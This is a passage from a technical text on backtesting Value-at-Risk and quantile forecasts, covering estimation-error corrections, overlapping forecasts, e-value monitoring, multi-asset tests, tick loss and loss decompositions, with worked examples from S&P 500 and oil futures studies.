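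Escanciano and Olmo simulated a bank that never updates. Returns followed a GARCH model with Student-t shocks, and the bank knew the model's form but had to estimate its parameters. With 250 estimation days and 500 forecasts, the size distortion under their formula is up to nine percentage points, so a nominal 5% test could reject a correct model about 14% of the time. The distortion is largest for a 5% VaR and smaller for 1% and 10%. Their simulated rejection rates followed the same pattern and rose with $T/R$. Joint tests of coverage and independence had smaller distortions, which were negligible at 1% coverage.

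Escanciano and Olmo correct the test by dividing by an estimate of $\sigma_u$ instead of by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In their simulations this brought the size closer to 5% without reducing power. With 500 estimation days, 500 forecasts of a 5% VaR and a size-adjusted 5% level, the corrected test rejected one faulty model in 61% of records and the usual test in 49%. Some of this gain in power is probably an artefact. A violation count takes few values, so the size of a size-adjusted test based on it often has to stay below 5%. The estimated $\sigma_u$ varies between records and breaks ties between equal counts, so the corrected test can get closer to 5%.

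Correcting for estimation error can change the test's result. In one example, a normal GARCH model was fitted to 250 days of S&P 500 returns at a time and tested on the next 250. In one period, the 5% VaR had four violations against an expected 12.5. The usual statistic of −2.47 rejects the model as too cautious, but the corrected statistic of −1.73 does not. The correction needs the model's derivatives and its estimation data, which a supervisor may not have. It also does not improve the normal approximation at 1% coverage, which is poor even when the parameters are known.

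An alternative is resampling, which Christoffersen and Gonçalves (2005) used in *Estimation Risk in Financial Risk Management* to put confidence bands around VaR forecasts that allow for estimation error. A tester can apply the same idea to a Monte Carlo p-value by simulating both the estimation sample and the test record from the fitted model, re-estimating the parameters on each simulated estimation sample, and then computing the forecasts and the test statistic. The p-value is only approximate because the simulations start from estimated parameters.

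Whether to correct the test for estimation error depends on its purpose. A bank that wants to know if its model has the right form should make the correction, since otherwise it may discard a good model because of an unlucky estimation sample. A supervisor who wants to know if the reported VaR is right has less reason to correct. If the VaR estimate is 4.5% too low, violations occur at a rate of 1.3%, and the bank holds too little capital whatever the cause.

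Engle and Manganelli found no estimation risk in their out-of-sample DQ test, but they assumed that the estimation sample was much longer than the test record, as it was in their data.

### Coverage within the estimation sample

Fitting a constant quantile to a sample fixes the number of violations in that sample, and fitting a quantile regression nearly does too. In a quantile regression, the forecast is a weighted sum of predictors plus a constant, with the weights chosen to minimise the total tick loss. Let $N_-$ be the number of days on which the outcome is below the fitted forecast and $N_0$ the number on which it equals the forecast.

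Raise every forecast by a tiny amount $\delta$. On each day with the outcome at or below the forecast, the loss rises by $(1-p)\delta$, and on each other day it falls by $p\delta$. At the minimum the total cannot fall, so

$$(1-p)(N_- + N_0) \ge p\,(T - N_- - N_0), \quad \text{which gives} \quad N_- + N_0 \ge pT.$$

Lowering every forecast by $\delta$ gives $N_- \le pT$ in the same way. The number of violations, $N_- + N_0$, therefore lies between $pT$ and $pT + N_0$. With continuous data, $N_0$ normally equals the number of coefficients. A 5% quantile regression with three coefficients, fitted to 1,000 days, has between 50 and 53 violations, even if its predictors are random numbers.

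In-sample tests can still find faults in a model's dynamics. In *Specification Tests in Parametric Value-at-Risk Models*, Escanciano and Olmo argue that banks should test a model in-sample before backtesting it, using tests that account for parameter estimation.

### Forecasts for several days ahead

Suppose a desk's daily profits are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Every evening the desk correctly forecasts the 1% quantile of its profit over the next two days, which is $-2.33\sqrt{2} = -3.29$. But Monday's forecast covers Tuesday and Wednesday, and Tuesday's covers Wednesday and Thursday, so a large loss on Wednesday can produce two violations.

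The two overlapping totals have a correlation of 0.5, and the probability that both fall below −3.29 is 0.00129. After one violation, the chance of another on the next forecast is 12.9% instead of 1%. In a year of 250 forecasts, a correct model produces 0.32 pairs of consecutive violations on average, compared with 0.025 for one-day forecasts. Those pairs count as clustering in the Markov test. The variance of the violation count is also 24% larger than the binomial formula gives, which affects Kupiec's test. For ten-day forecasts, the chance that a violation is followed by another on the next forecast is about 54%.

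This is consistent with the null hypothesis that the forecast is right given what the desk knew. On Tuesday evening, the desk doesn't yet know whether Monday's two-day forecast will end in a violation, because the forecast period runs through Wednesday. For $h$-day forecasts, only violations at least $h$ forecasts old can serve as predictors.

The simplest remedy is to keep every $h$-th forecast, so that the periods do not overlap. The one-day tests then apply, but a year of two-day 1% forecasts shrinks to 125 forecasts and 1.25 expected violations. A tester can recover some of the lost information by testing the odd-numbered and even-numbered forecasts separately and rejecting if either p-value is below 2.5%. For ten-day forecasts, each of the ten subsets has only 25 forecasts a year.

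Another approach uses every forecast and adjusts the variance. In *Semiparametric Conditional Quantile Models for Financial Returns and Realized Volatility*, Filip Žikeš and Jozef Baruník regressed the violation indicator on a constant and its own lags of $h$, $2h$ and more days. They then used a Wald test, which compares the estimated coefficients with their values under the null hypothesis, and took the variance from the Newey–West formula, which accounts for correlation between nearby days. In their simulations the test worked in very large samples but was heavily oversized even with 1,000 observations, probably because overlapping violations arrive in a few clusters and the formula has to estimate the variance from those. Žikeš and Baruník knew of no reliable alternative in 2013.

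Monte Carlo p-values solve this problem for one-day forecasts but not for overlapping multi-day forecasts, where the null hypothesis does not fix the joint distribution of the violations. The dependence between overlapping periods varies with the distribution of daily profits, so the tester would have to simulate from a full model of those profits.

More recent work puts the forecast itself at the centre. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, developed tests that cover several horizons and several quantile levels together. They build on the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which in its quantile form fits

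$$Q_p(y \mid q) = a + b\,q,$$

where $Q_p(y \mid q)$ is the $p$-quantile of the outcome given the forecast. If the forecast is right given the information that it contains, a property called autocalibration, then $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Take the desk whose correct forecast is always −10 million dollars but whose system adds or subtracts 1 million at random. The true quantile does not move with the forecast, so the regression has $a = -10$ million and $b = 0$.

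Autocalibration does not restrict how violations at different dates depend on each other, so it suits overlapping forecasts. It is a weaker requirement than a correct dynamic specification, since a forecaster who ignores public information can satisfy it. Fosten and colleagues therefore extend their tests to larger information sets. They apply the tests to financial returns and US macroeconomic series.

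### Testing every day

A supervisor who receives a new forecast and outcome each day will want to test continuously. Suppose the supervisor computes the exact one-sided binomial p-value of the violation count every evening, starting on day 1, and rejects the 1% VaR model as soon as the p-value is 5% or less. Over a 250-day year, this happens if the first violation comes within 5 days, the second within 35, the third within 82, the fourth within 137, the fifth within 198 or the sixth within 250. The daily check rejects a correct model in 15% of years, while a single test on day 250 rejects it in 4.1%. Over enough years, the daily check is certain to reject it.

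An e-value is a measure of evidence designed for this situation, calculated as the value of a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Ruodu Wang describes it as the payoff of a fair bet against the forecasts. If the forecasts are right, a 1 dollar stake returns at most 1 dollar on average, so a large payoff is evidence that they are wrong. *E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2025) develops a method for testing risk forecasts with e-values.

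For a violation, the bet pays $I_t/p$. At 1% coverage, a stake of 1 dollar returns 100 dollars on a day with a violation and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 1 if the forecast is right and less if it is too cautious. The bettor starts with wealth $M_0 = 1$ and stakes a fraction $\lambda_t$ of it each day, choosing the fraction from what is known the evening before:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left(1 - \lambda_t + \lambda_t \frac{I_t}{p}\right).$$

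The supervisor rejects the model as soon as $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% test. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability of ever rejecting a correct model is at most $\alpha$, because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average. A bettor who stops on reaching 20 has an expected final wealth of at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most one in 20. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, stress that such guarantees hold under continuous monitoring and stopping for any reason.

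If the true violation probability is $\pi$, the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run is $\lambda = (\pi - p)/(1-p)$. A violation then multiplies wealth by $\pi/p$, and a quiet day multiplies it by $(1-\pi)/(1-p)$. Wealth is therefore the likelihood ratio between a violation rate of $\pi$ and the stated rate $p$. For a bettor who always assumes 2%, a violation doubles wealth and a quiet day reduces it by about 1%. Banks A and B both end the year at 2.66 because, with a constant stake, final wealth depends only on the number of violations.

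The bettor can detect clusters only if the stake depends on past violations. Suppose the bettor assumes a 2% chance of a violation on ordinary days but 10% on the day after one. Against bank B, 100 days without a violation reduce the bettor's wealth, which is 0.72 after the first violation on day 101. The violations on days 102 and 103 each multiply it by ten, so it reaches 72 and the supervisor rejects the model that evening. Against bank A, the bettor's wealth is 1.7 at the end of the year. The guarantee holds only if the bettor fixes the rule in advance, whereas the 10% here was chosen to fit bank B's violations.

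### Choosing the stakes and the threshold

Wang and colleagues proposed rules for setting the stake from the data. One uses the stake that would have made wealth grow fastest on the past e-values. For violations, this means setting $\pi$ to the violation rate to date and staking nothing if that rate is at or below $p$. Another rule compares past losses with today's forecast instead of the forecasts made for those days. The default method, GREM, averages the wealth from the two.

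The main application is expected shortfall, which has no simple test like counting violations. With losses counted as positive, the e-value for a 99% forecast is the loss beyond the VaR, divided by 1% of the forecast gap between the expected shortfall and the VaR. It is zero on days without a violation. Ruodu Wang reports that, on the NASDAQ Composite index from 2005 to 2021, the method decisively rejected forecasts based on past returns or normal shocks within months of the 2007–2008 crisis. Models with fatter tails took longer to reject, and forecasts set 10% above those of one such model were never rejected. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes the need for a VaR forecast.

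Protection against repeated looks reduces power. In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) simulated how many days the method needs to reject faulty 99% forecasts in 80% of records. They used the strict threshold of 20 and a lower one of 3.5. The lower threshold comes from the rule $1/\sqrt{\alpha} - 1$, which the statistician Glenn Shafer suggested for an approximate 5% test.

| Fault in the forecasts | Days at threshold 3.5 | Days at threshold 20 |
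|---|---|---|
| VaR and expected shortfall 30% too small, normal losses | 147 | 276 |
| VaR and expected shortfall 20% too small, normal losses | 384 | 653 |
| VaR and expected shortfall 10% too small, normal losses | 1,708 | 2,861 |
| Normal model for Student-t losses (5 degrees of freedom) | 1,218 | 2,114 |
| Correct VaR, gap to expected shortfall half the true size | 3,670 | over 6,000 |

A VaR that is 10% too small has a violation rate of about 1.8%, and detecting it with the strict threshold takes more than eleven years. Large errors show up within months, so daily monitoring is most useful for detecting those.

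When forecasts of normally distributed losses were correct, wealth reached 3.5 within 1,000 days in 3.7% of the simulations and 20 in only 0.16%. The lower threshold therefore looks like a reasonable 5% test, and Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend it. But the simulations support it only for the betting rules, distributions and record lengths they covered. Ville's inequality guarantees only that the false alarm rate at 3.5 stays below 29%.

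The amount of past data the betting rule uses also matters. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated losses whose volatility rises and falls in a long cycle, with forecasts that assume it is constant. GREM reached 3.5 within 1,000 days in 36% of the simulations, compared with 65% for a version that learns from only the last 50 days. Using only recent data lets the bettor raise the stake during turbulent spells and lower it afterwards. When the forecasts were equally wrong throughout, the 50-day version did slightly worse.

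### Many assets at once

A bank may forecast VaR for hundreds of assets. If a tester checks 100 correct models with independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each test to 0.05%. For a 1% VaR and one year of data, the one-sided binomial test then rejects a model only if it has ten or more violations, which is where the Basel red zone begins. If a model's true violation rate is 3%, the test rejects it in 22% of years.

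Pooling adds up the violations of all assets. One hundred assets produce 250 expected violations a year, enough for a reliable test of the average rate. However, if half the assets have a rate of 0.5% and the other half 1.5%, the errors cancel and the pooled test does not detect them.

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting*, pool within overlapping groups instead. They arrange the assets in a circle and take every run of $g$ neighbours as a group. For each group they compute a standardised difference between the actual and expected violations, and the test statistic is the largest of these in absolute value. If the number of assets and $g$ have no common divisor greater than 1, nonzero errors in the individual assets cannot cancel in every group. With three assets in groups of two, for example, cancelling would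 require $e_1 = -e_2$, $e_2 = -e_3$ and $e_3 = -e_1$, which is possible only if all three errors are zero. With four assets in groups of two, errors of $+1, -1, +1, -1$ would cancel in every group.

The groups overlap and the assets move together, so the statistic has no standard distribution. Chen and Zhou multiply each day's group totals by a random normal number, the same one for all groups, and recompute the maximum. They repeat this many times and use the 95th percentile of the results as the cutoff. Using one multiplier per day preserves the dependence between assets on that day. Their proof requires the dependence to fade quickly along some ordering of the assets. That condition may not hold for share prices that all fall in a market crash, so a tester should simulate the test's size for the portfolio before relying on it.

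E-values can also combine evidence across assets. If each asset's bet is fair given everything known the day before, the average wealth across assets also comes from a fair game, however strongly the assets depend on each other. The supervisor can monitor that average daily and reject when it reaches 20. The average works best when many forecasts share a fault. If only one of 100 models is wrong and the other bets end near zero, that asset's wealth has to reach about 2,000 before the supervisor rejects.

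## Return and realized-volatility forecasts: coverage compared with accuracy

The tests so far check whether violations occur at the stated rate and are unpredictable. An analyst choosing between several forecasts of the same quantile also wants to know which is most accurate, and that may not be the one with the best coverage. In *Semiparametric Conditional Quantile Models for Financial Returns and Realized Volatility*, Žikeš and Baruník compared forecasts on both coverage and accuracy, using returns and volatility of two futures contracts.

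### The competing forecasts

Their data are prices of S&P 500 futures from January 1997 to June 2008 and of West Texas Intermediate crude oil futures from September 2001 to August 2008. A day's realized variance is the sum of its squared five-minute returns, and its realized volatility, $v_t$, is the square root of that sum. They kept the last 500 days of each record for testing and estimated the models on a rolling window of earlier data.

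The models they propose are linear quantile regressions. The simplest one for returns is

$$q_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v_{t-1},$$

with separate coefficients for each coverage level. For S&P 500 returns, $\beta_1$ is −1.12 at the 5% level and 1.43 at the 95% level, so a volatile day pushes both tails of the next day's forecast outwards. Larger versions add the VIX, or a similar index that Žikeš and Baruník built from oil options, and split the realized variance into parts. For the S&P 500, the part that comes from falling prices carried nearly all the information about the next day's tails, and sudden price jumps carried almost none.

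They compared these regressions with two established approaches. One is a CAViaR model, in which today's quantile depends on yesterday's quantile and on the size of yesterday's return:

$$q_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2\, q_{t-1} + \beta_3\, |y_{t-1}|.$$

Some versions add realized volatility or the VIX to this equation. The other model is a lognormal-normal mixture. It assumes that the logarithm of realized variance has long memory and normal shocks, and that each day's return is that day's realized volatility times a standard normal draw. One set of parameters then gives every quantile of both returns and volatility.

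### How many degrees of freedom

Žikeš and Baruník used the logit DQ test with five lags and Monte Carlo p-values. Their printed regression has eleven coefficients (a constant, five past violations and five forecasts), but their p-values imply only six. This is easiest to check with the median forecasts, because half of all days are violations there and the chi-squared approximation should be accurate. One in-sample median forecast has a statistic of 14.43 and a p-value of 0.025, which matches a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom. With eleven degrees of freedom, the p-value would be 0.21.

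The most likely explanation is that they used a constant and five past violations and left out the forecasts. If so, their test is weaker than its name suggests, because it needs the forecast as a predictor to detect noise in the forecasts. The simulated p-values also differ from the chi-squared ones in the tails. For the mixture's 5% quantile forecast of the S&P 500, the statistic over 500 days is 7.83. They report a p-value of 0.34, but the chi-squared distribution gives 0.25.

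### Equal coverage, different verdicts

The table gives the out-of-sample results for five forecasts of the 90% quantile of S&P 500 returns.

| Forecast | Days at or below | DQ statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAViaR | 92.6% | 22.94 | 0.001 |
| CAViaR with realized volatility | 89.6% | 15.59 | 0.027 |
| CAViaR with realized measures and the VIX | 89.6% | 6.25 | 0.43 |
| Regression on realized volatility | 91.8% | 9.36 | 0.19 |
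| Lognormal-normal mixture | 90.4% | 12.89 | 0.054 |

The plain CAViaR forecast was too high on average, since 463 of the 500 returns fell at or below it rather than the expected 450. Kupiec's statistic for that count is 4.1, just above its 5% cutoff. The count therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the DQ statistic, which is 22.9. The rest comes from the order in which returns fell above or below the forecast.

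The two extended CAViaR forecasts have the same coverage, 448 of 500 days, so coverage alone cannot distinguish them. The DQ test rejects the one that uses realized volatility but does not reject the one that also uses the VIX. A likely reason is that option prices reflect news before past returns do, so the forecast with the VIX adjusted sooner when volatility changed.

These rejections need some caution because the study includes 90 out-of-sample DQ tests of return forecasts, covering nine models, five quantiles and two contracts. Five of the tests reject at the 5% level, and 4.5 would do so on average if every forecast were correct. The smallest p-value is 0.001, and 90 independent tests of correct forecasts would produce one that small about 9% of the time. Žikeš and Baruník conclude that all the models perform well, but with 500 days the tests would also miss many faulty models.

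A joint test with six degrees of freedom can also miss a plain failure of coverage. The CAViaR model with realized volatility had 37 violations of its 5% forecast for the S&P 500, against an expected 25. Kupiec's test rejects correct coverage with a p-value of 0.02. The DQ test does not reject, with a p-value of 0.54. Its statistic is 6.1, of which about 5.3 comes from the number of violations.

### Quantiles of volatility

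Some investments, such as variance swaps, depend directly on volatility. The buyer of a variance swap receives the realized variance over the life of the contract minus a fixed strike, multiplied by an agreed dollar amount. The seller loses money when volatility is high, so the seller's Value-at-Risk comes from an upper quantile of realized variance. Suppose for simplicity that the swap covers a single day, though actual swaps run for weeks or months, and that the strike is 1.0 (a daily volatility of 1%) and the dollar amount is 1 million. If the 95% quantile of tomorrow's realized volatility is 1.6%, the corresponding variance is 2.56, and the seller has a 5% chance of losing more than 1.56 million dollars.

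For these quantiles, Žikeš and Baruník adapted the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model of Fulvio Corsi, which predicts volatility from its level over the past day, week and month:

$$q_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v_{t-1} + \beta_5 \bar v_{t-1}^{(5)} + \beta_{22}\, \bar v_{t-1}^{(22)},$$

where $\bar v^{(5)}$ and $\bar v^{(22)}$ are averages over the last 5 and 22 trading days. In the original model this equation predicts the mean. Here each quantile has its own coefficients, which differ a great deal. For the S&P 500, yesterday's volatility has a coefficient of 0.37 in the equation for the median and 0.78 in the equation for the 95% quantile.

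The estimated equations give a wider forecast distribution when volatility is high. If volatility has been 1% for a month, they put tomorrow's median at 0.93% and the 95% quantile at 1.44%. If it has been 2% for a month, they give 1.78% and 2.83%. The gap roughly doubles, from 0.51 to 1.05 percentage points, so a seller of variance faces more uncertainty when volatility is already high.

In the oil market, volatility was higher on Wednesdays, and an indicator for that day was significant in every equation, even those that allowed for price jumps. Without the indicator, outcomes would exceed a model's upper quantile forecasts too often on Wednesdays, and a DQ regression that includes the weekday could detect this.

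A forecast can have nearly correct coverage and still fail the DQ test. Within the estimation sample, the mixture's 95% quantile for S&P 500 volatility had coverage of 94.8%, but its DQ statistic was 33.1, with a p-value below 0.001. The days on which volatility exceeded the forecast were predictable from earlier ones. One plausible cause is the assumption that shocks to log volatility always have the same variance. If volatility is steady in some periods and erratic in others, high outcomes will cluster in the erratic periods. The regression on past volatility had coverage of 94.9% for the same quantile and a DQ p-value of 0.41.

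The regressions did less well out of sample than their DQ results suggest. S&P 500 volatility exceeded the 90% quantile forecast from the regression with the VIX on 69 of 500 days, against an expected 50. The joint DQ test again failed to detect this, with a p-value of 0.18, but Kupiec's test of the count gives a statistic of 7.3 and a p-value of 0.007. A seller of variance who relied on that forecast would have understated the risk.

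### Tick loss

Accuracy needs a different measure. The tick loss of a forecast $q$ when the outcome is $y$ is

$$L_p(q,y) = (p - \mathbf{1}\{y<q\})(y-q).$$

The penalty per unit of distance is $p$ when the outcome is above the forecast and $1-p$ when it is below. For a 1% quantile forecast of −10.1 million dollars, the penalty is 2.475 million on a day with a loss of 12.6 million and 0.122 million on a day with a profit of 2.1 million.

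Under this formula, forecasters have an incentive to report their quantile forecasts honestly. Raising the forecast $q$ by a tiny amount $\delta$ changes the expected loss by $\delta\,[F(q)-p]$, where $F(q)$ is the probability of an outcome at or below $q$, so the expected loss is smallest at the true $p$-quantile, where $F(q)=p$. Forecasters with extra information can still issue the forecast they would have made without it, so using that information well can only lower their expected loss.

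The lazy forecast, which ignores the coin that sets the desk's volatility, has an average tick loss of 48,400 dollars a day, compared with 40,000 for the correct forecast. A violation count does not distinguish the two forecasts.

Average losses also vary by chance, so a comparison needs a standard error. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the usual test in 1995. Let $d_t$ be the loss of one forecast on day $t$ minus the loss of the other, and let $\bar d$ be its average over $T$ days. The statistic is

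$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/T}},$$

where $\hat V$ estimates the long-run variance of $d_t$ and allows for correlation between days where there is any. Under the null hypothesis that the two forecasts have equal expected loss, $DM$ is approximately standard normal in long records. In the example with the coin, the test would need roughly 330 days to favour the correct forecast over the lazy one with 80% power. That is fast for a 1% quantile, but the tester must have the better forecast to compare with.

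The true quantile is not observed in real data, so we cannot use real data to check whether ranking forecasts by tick loss matches ranking them by distance from the true quantile. In *Modeling and Evaluating Conditional Quantile Dynamics in VaR Forecasts*, Cipollini, Gallo and Palandri (2023) found that the two rankings were very similar in simulations, where the true quantile is known. They note, however, that tick loss lacks the theoretical guarantees that some loss functions have for variance forecasts.

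### Better coverage, worse loss

The results for the 5% quantile of S&P 500 returns show how much coverage and accuracy can differ. Žikeš and Baruník compared each forecast with a benchmark. The benchmark, a regression on realized measures and the VIX, had coverage of 5.6%. A positive Diebold–Mariano statistic means the forecast was less accurate than the benchmark.

| Forecast of the 5% quantile | Coverage | DQ p-value | Tick loss | Diebold–Mariano statistic |
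|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAViaR | 5.0% | 0.58 | 0.103 | 2.51 |
| Regression on realized volatility | 5.6% | 0.76 | 0.098 | 1.47 |
| Lognormal-normal mixture | 6.6% | 0.34 | 0.088 | −4.61 |

The CAViaR forecast had exactly the right number of violations and passed the DQ test, but it was significantly less accurate than the benchmark. The mixture had the worst coverage of the three but the lowest loss. At the 10% level, its coverage was 11.6%, compared with 10.4% for the benchmark, and its loss was 0.149, compared with 0.159. Adding realized volatility to the CAViaR model removed its disadvantage in accuracy.

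The study reports the same conflict for crude oil, but this doesn't match its tables. The mixture was again significantly more accurate in the left tail, with statistics of −3.19 and −2.74. Its coverage was also better, at 5.0% and 10.2% for the two levels, compared with 4.6% and 11.2% for the benchmark.

The mixture's lead in the one-day volatility forecasts is suspiciously large. Its tick loss for the 90% and 95% quantiles of S&P 500 volatility was about 31% below that of the best regression one day ahead, but it had no advantage five days ahead. Volatility also stayed at or below the one-day forecast of the 95% quantile on 97.8% of days, so the forecasts were much too wide for the model's actual errors. A timing error that let the one-day forecasts use some data from the day being forecast would produce this pattern, but the tables don't show whether that happened. The mixture's return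 forecasts depend on the same volatility forecasts, so the evidence for their lower loss is weaker than a statistic of −4.61 suggests.

### Splitting the loss

A single average loss does not show why one forecast beats another. Dimitriadis and Puke split it into parts by asking how much better the forecast would have been after a simple correction. They fit the quantile form of the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which gives a recalibrated forecast $\hat a + \hat b\,q_t$. They also compute the single constant that would have had the lowest loss over the whole record, which is the empirical quantile of the outcomes. If $\bar L$, $\bar L_C$ and $\bar L_R$ are the average losses of the original forecast, the recalibrated forecast and the constant, then

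$$\bar L = \underbrace{(\bar L - \bar L_C)}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(\bar L_R - \bar L_C)}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar L_R}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Miscalibration is how much correcting the forecast reduces its loss. Discrimination is how much the corrected forecast improves on a constant forecast, so it measures how well the forecast separates dangerous days from quiet ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every forecaster.

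Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative if the regression minimises the same loss function that the decomposition uses. The regression can choose $a=0$ and $b=1$, which gives the original forecast, or $b=0$, which gives a constant forecast, so the loss of the recalibrated forecast is no higher than the loss of either one.

The example of the desk with the coin illustrates the parts. We add a third forecaster, who sees the coin but reports the 2% quantile as if it were the 1% quantile. The table gives long-run averages in thousands of dollars a day.

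| Forecaster | Violation rate | Tick loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 40.0 | 0 | 8.4 | 48.4 |
| Lazy, ignores the coin | 1% | 48.4 | 0 | 0 | 48.4 |
| Sees the coin, reports the 2% quantile | 2% | 41.8 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 48.4 |

Over 1,000 days, Kupiec's test would usually reject the third forecaster and rarely reject the lazy one, even though the third is much better by tick loss. Multiplying the third forecaster's numbers by 1.13 would make them perfect. The lazy forecaster uses the same number every day, so changing that number would not help identify which days are dangerous.

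A difference in either component between two real forecasts may be due to chance, and earlier users of such splits had no formal way to check. Dimitriadis and Puke supply the tests. The natural approach is to divide the difference by its standard error, as Diebold and Mariano do, and use the normal distribution. That approximation breaks down if both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since both estimated miscalibrations then shrink towards zero too fast. They therefore calculate the normal p-value $p^+$ and also the p-values $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the hypotheses that each forecast has no miscalibration at all. Their combined p-value is

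$$\min\{1,\ \max(p^+,\ 2\min(p_1,p_2))\}.$$

The test rejects only if the difference is significant and at least one of the forecasts is clearly miscalibrated. A test of equal discrimination works the same way.

In simulations with 500 observations, these tests mostly rejected true hypotheses no more often than the nominal 10%, but the discrimination test rejected them somewhat too often at the 1% quantile. When two forecasts differed in only one component, the test of that component detected the difference more often than the Diebold–Mariano test, which is affected by noise in both components. For example, in a comparison of two surveys of US inflation forecasts, professional forecasters did not have a significantly lower squared error than consumers (p = 0.28), but they discriminated significantly better (p = 0.037).

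### Historical Simulation on the S&P 500

Dimitriadis and Puke then forecast the 1% and 5% VaR of S&P 500 futures for 3,617 days from January 2008 to January 2022. They used data from 2000 to 2007 to estimate a GARCH model, an asymmetric GARCH model with Student-t shocks, the HAR model and a related model of realized volatility. They multiplied each model's volatility forecast by a quantile of the normal or the Student-t distribution to get the VaR. They also used Historical Simulation with the last 250 days of data. The table gives their main results at 1% coverage, where uncertainty is 5.58.

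| Forecast | Violation rate | Mincer–Zarnowitz p-value | DQ p-value | Tick loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, from realized volatility | 2.3% | 0.003 | below 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.27 | 1.83 |
| GARCH, normal shocks | 1.8% | 0.006 | 0.016 | 4.09 | 0.15 | 1.64 |
| Historical Simulation | 1.3% | 0.32 | 0.004 | 5.11 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The Mincer–Zarnowitz test rejected every forecast except Historical Simulation, which was the least accurate. Its loss was 27% higher than the HAR model's, a difference significant at the 1% level. The HAR and GARCH losses did not differ significantly.

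Historical Simulation can be better calibrated than the HAR forecast and still be less accurate. It barely changes from one day to the next, so it has little variation that could be wrong and is easy to calibrate. The HAR forecast varies much more, which leaves more room for error but also gives far more information about which days are dangerous. Recalibration would lower the HAR forecast's loss to 3.75 and Historical Simulation's only to 5.04.

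The HAR model's problems at the 1% level probably come mostly from the normal distribution it assumes, which makes extreme losses too rare. This matters much more at 1% than at 5%. At 5%, the HAR forecast had a violation rate of 5.4% and passed all seven backtests. Historical Simulation had a rate of 5.2%, closer to the target, but failed four of the tests, including both versions of the DQ test and the Mincer–Zarnowitz test. The comparison at 1% also favours Historical Simulation because it updated its data every day, while the other models kept their parameters from the end of 2007.

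Historical Simulation's good result at 1% depends on the choice of test. It passed Kupiec's test, Christoffersen's joint test, the Mincer–Zarnowitz test and a one-sided test that also uses the forecast. It failed a one-sided binomial count (p = 0.024) and both DQ tests, which use violations up to four days old. The GARCH forecast also did poorly on the DQ tests, but its p-values were slightly higher. Historical Simulation is inaccurate because it responds slowly to changes in volatility, which a dynamic test can detect.

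The variance forecasts in the same study show a milder version of the conflict. Dimitriadis and Puke compared them with the realized variance using the QLIKE loss, which is $y/x - \log(y/x) - 1$ for a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$ and penalizes forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high. The average loss was 1.78 for the HAR model and 2.52 for the GARCH model, and the HAR forecast's discrimination was better by 0.78. The Mincer–Zarnowitz test nevertheless rejected the HAR forecast (p = 0.001) and not the GARCH forecast (p = 0.99). The HAR forecast's miscalibration was only 0.034, about 2% of its loss, but with 14 years of data a calibration test can reject a forecast for a fault too small to matter.

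### What a supervisor rewards

These results matter for banks because the Basel rules set a bank's capital multiplier by counting violations of its 1% VaR, and forecast accuracy does not affect it. If violations were independent, a bank with the HAR model's violation rate of 2.3% would have five or more in 68% of years and face a higher multiplier. At Historical Simulation's rate of 1.3%, that would happen in 23% of years. The true figure for Historical Simulation is uncertain because its violations cluster, which would make bad years worse and good years better. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that supervisors using this kind of rule can label the best forecasts invalid and accept ones that respond slowly to an emerging crisis.

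Rejecting the HAR forecast was correct despite this incentive, because the forecast understated the 1% VaR and a bank that used it would have held too little capital for its stated risk. The supervisor's rejection would do harm only if the bank responded by switching to Historical Simulation. The bank could instead use the same volatility forecast in filtered Historical Simulation, which rescales past returns and should repair most of the miscalibration while keeping the information in realized volatility. But the violation count alone gives the bank no reason to choose the filtered method over the cruder one.

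A supervisor who replaced the backtests with a loss comparison could reward a bank for understating its risk. The forecaster who sees the coin and reports the 2% quantile beats the lazy forecaster by 6,600 dollars a day, although the reported VaR is always too small. The loss also has no absolute scale. An average tick loss of 40,000 dollars may be excellent for one desk and poor for another, so a supervisor with a single bank's forecasts needs a benchmark, and the bank's own data may be the only place to get one. The constant forecast in the uncertainty term is a minimal benchmark, but a bank can beat it with a poor model.

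Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, defend coverage as a criterion because a regulator or policy institution chooses the probability in advance and needs a forecast that delivers it. They therefore compare models by how close their coverage is to that probability. For each day, their method estimates the probability of a violation, given the predictors of all the models under comparison, and subtracts the stated probability. It then averages a loss function of these differences, such as their squares, and favours the model with the smaller average.

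This measure detects errors that an average violation rate hides. On the desk with the coin, the lazy forecaster's violation probability is almost exactly one percentage point too low on calm days and one point too high on rough days, and these errors no longer cancel. But the forecaster who reports the 2% quantile is also wrong by one percentage point every day, so the two tie, even though the second forecaster's quantiles are much more useful and need only a constant multiplier to be right. Rankings by coverage error and by tick loss serve different purposes, so a report needs both if it is to cover both purposes.

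Corradi and colleagues applied their tests to Growth-at-Risk, a low quantile of future economic growth that central banks and the International Monetary Fund use to monitor recession risk. The benchmark model predicted this quantile from an index of US financial conditions. No competing model beat the benchmark for quarterly GDP growth, but some did for monthly industrial production one quarter ahead. Corradi and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger monthly sample, which gives the tests more power.

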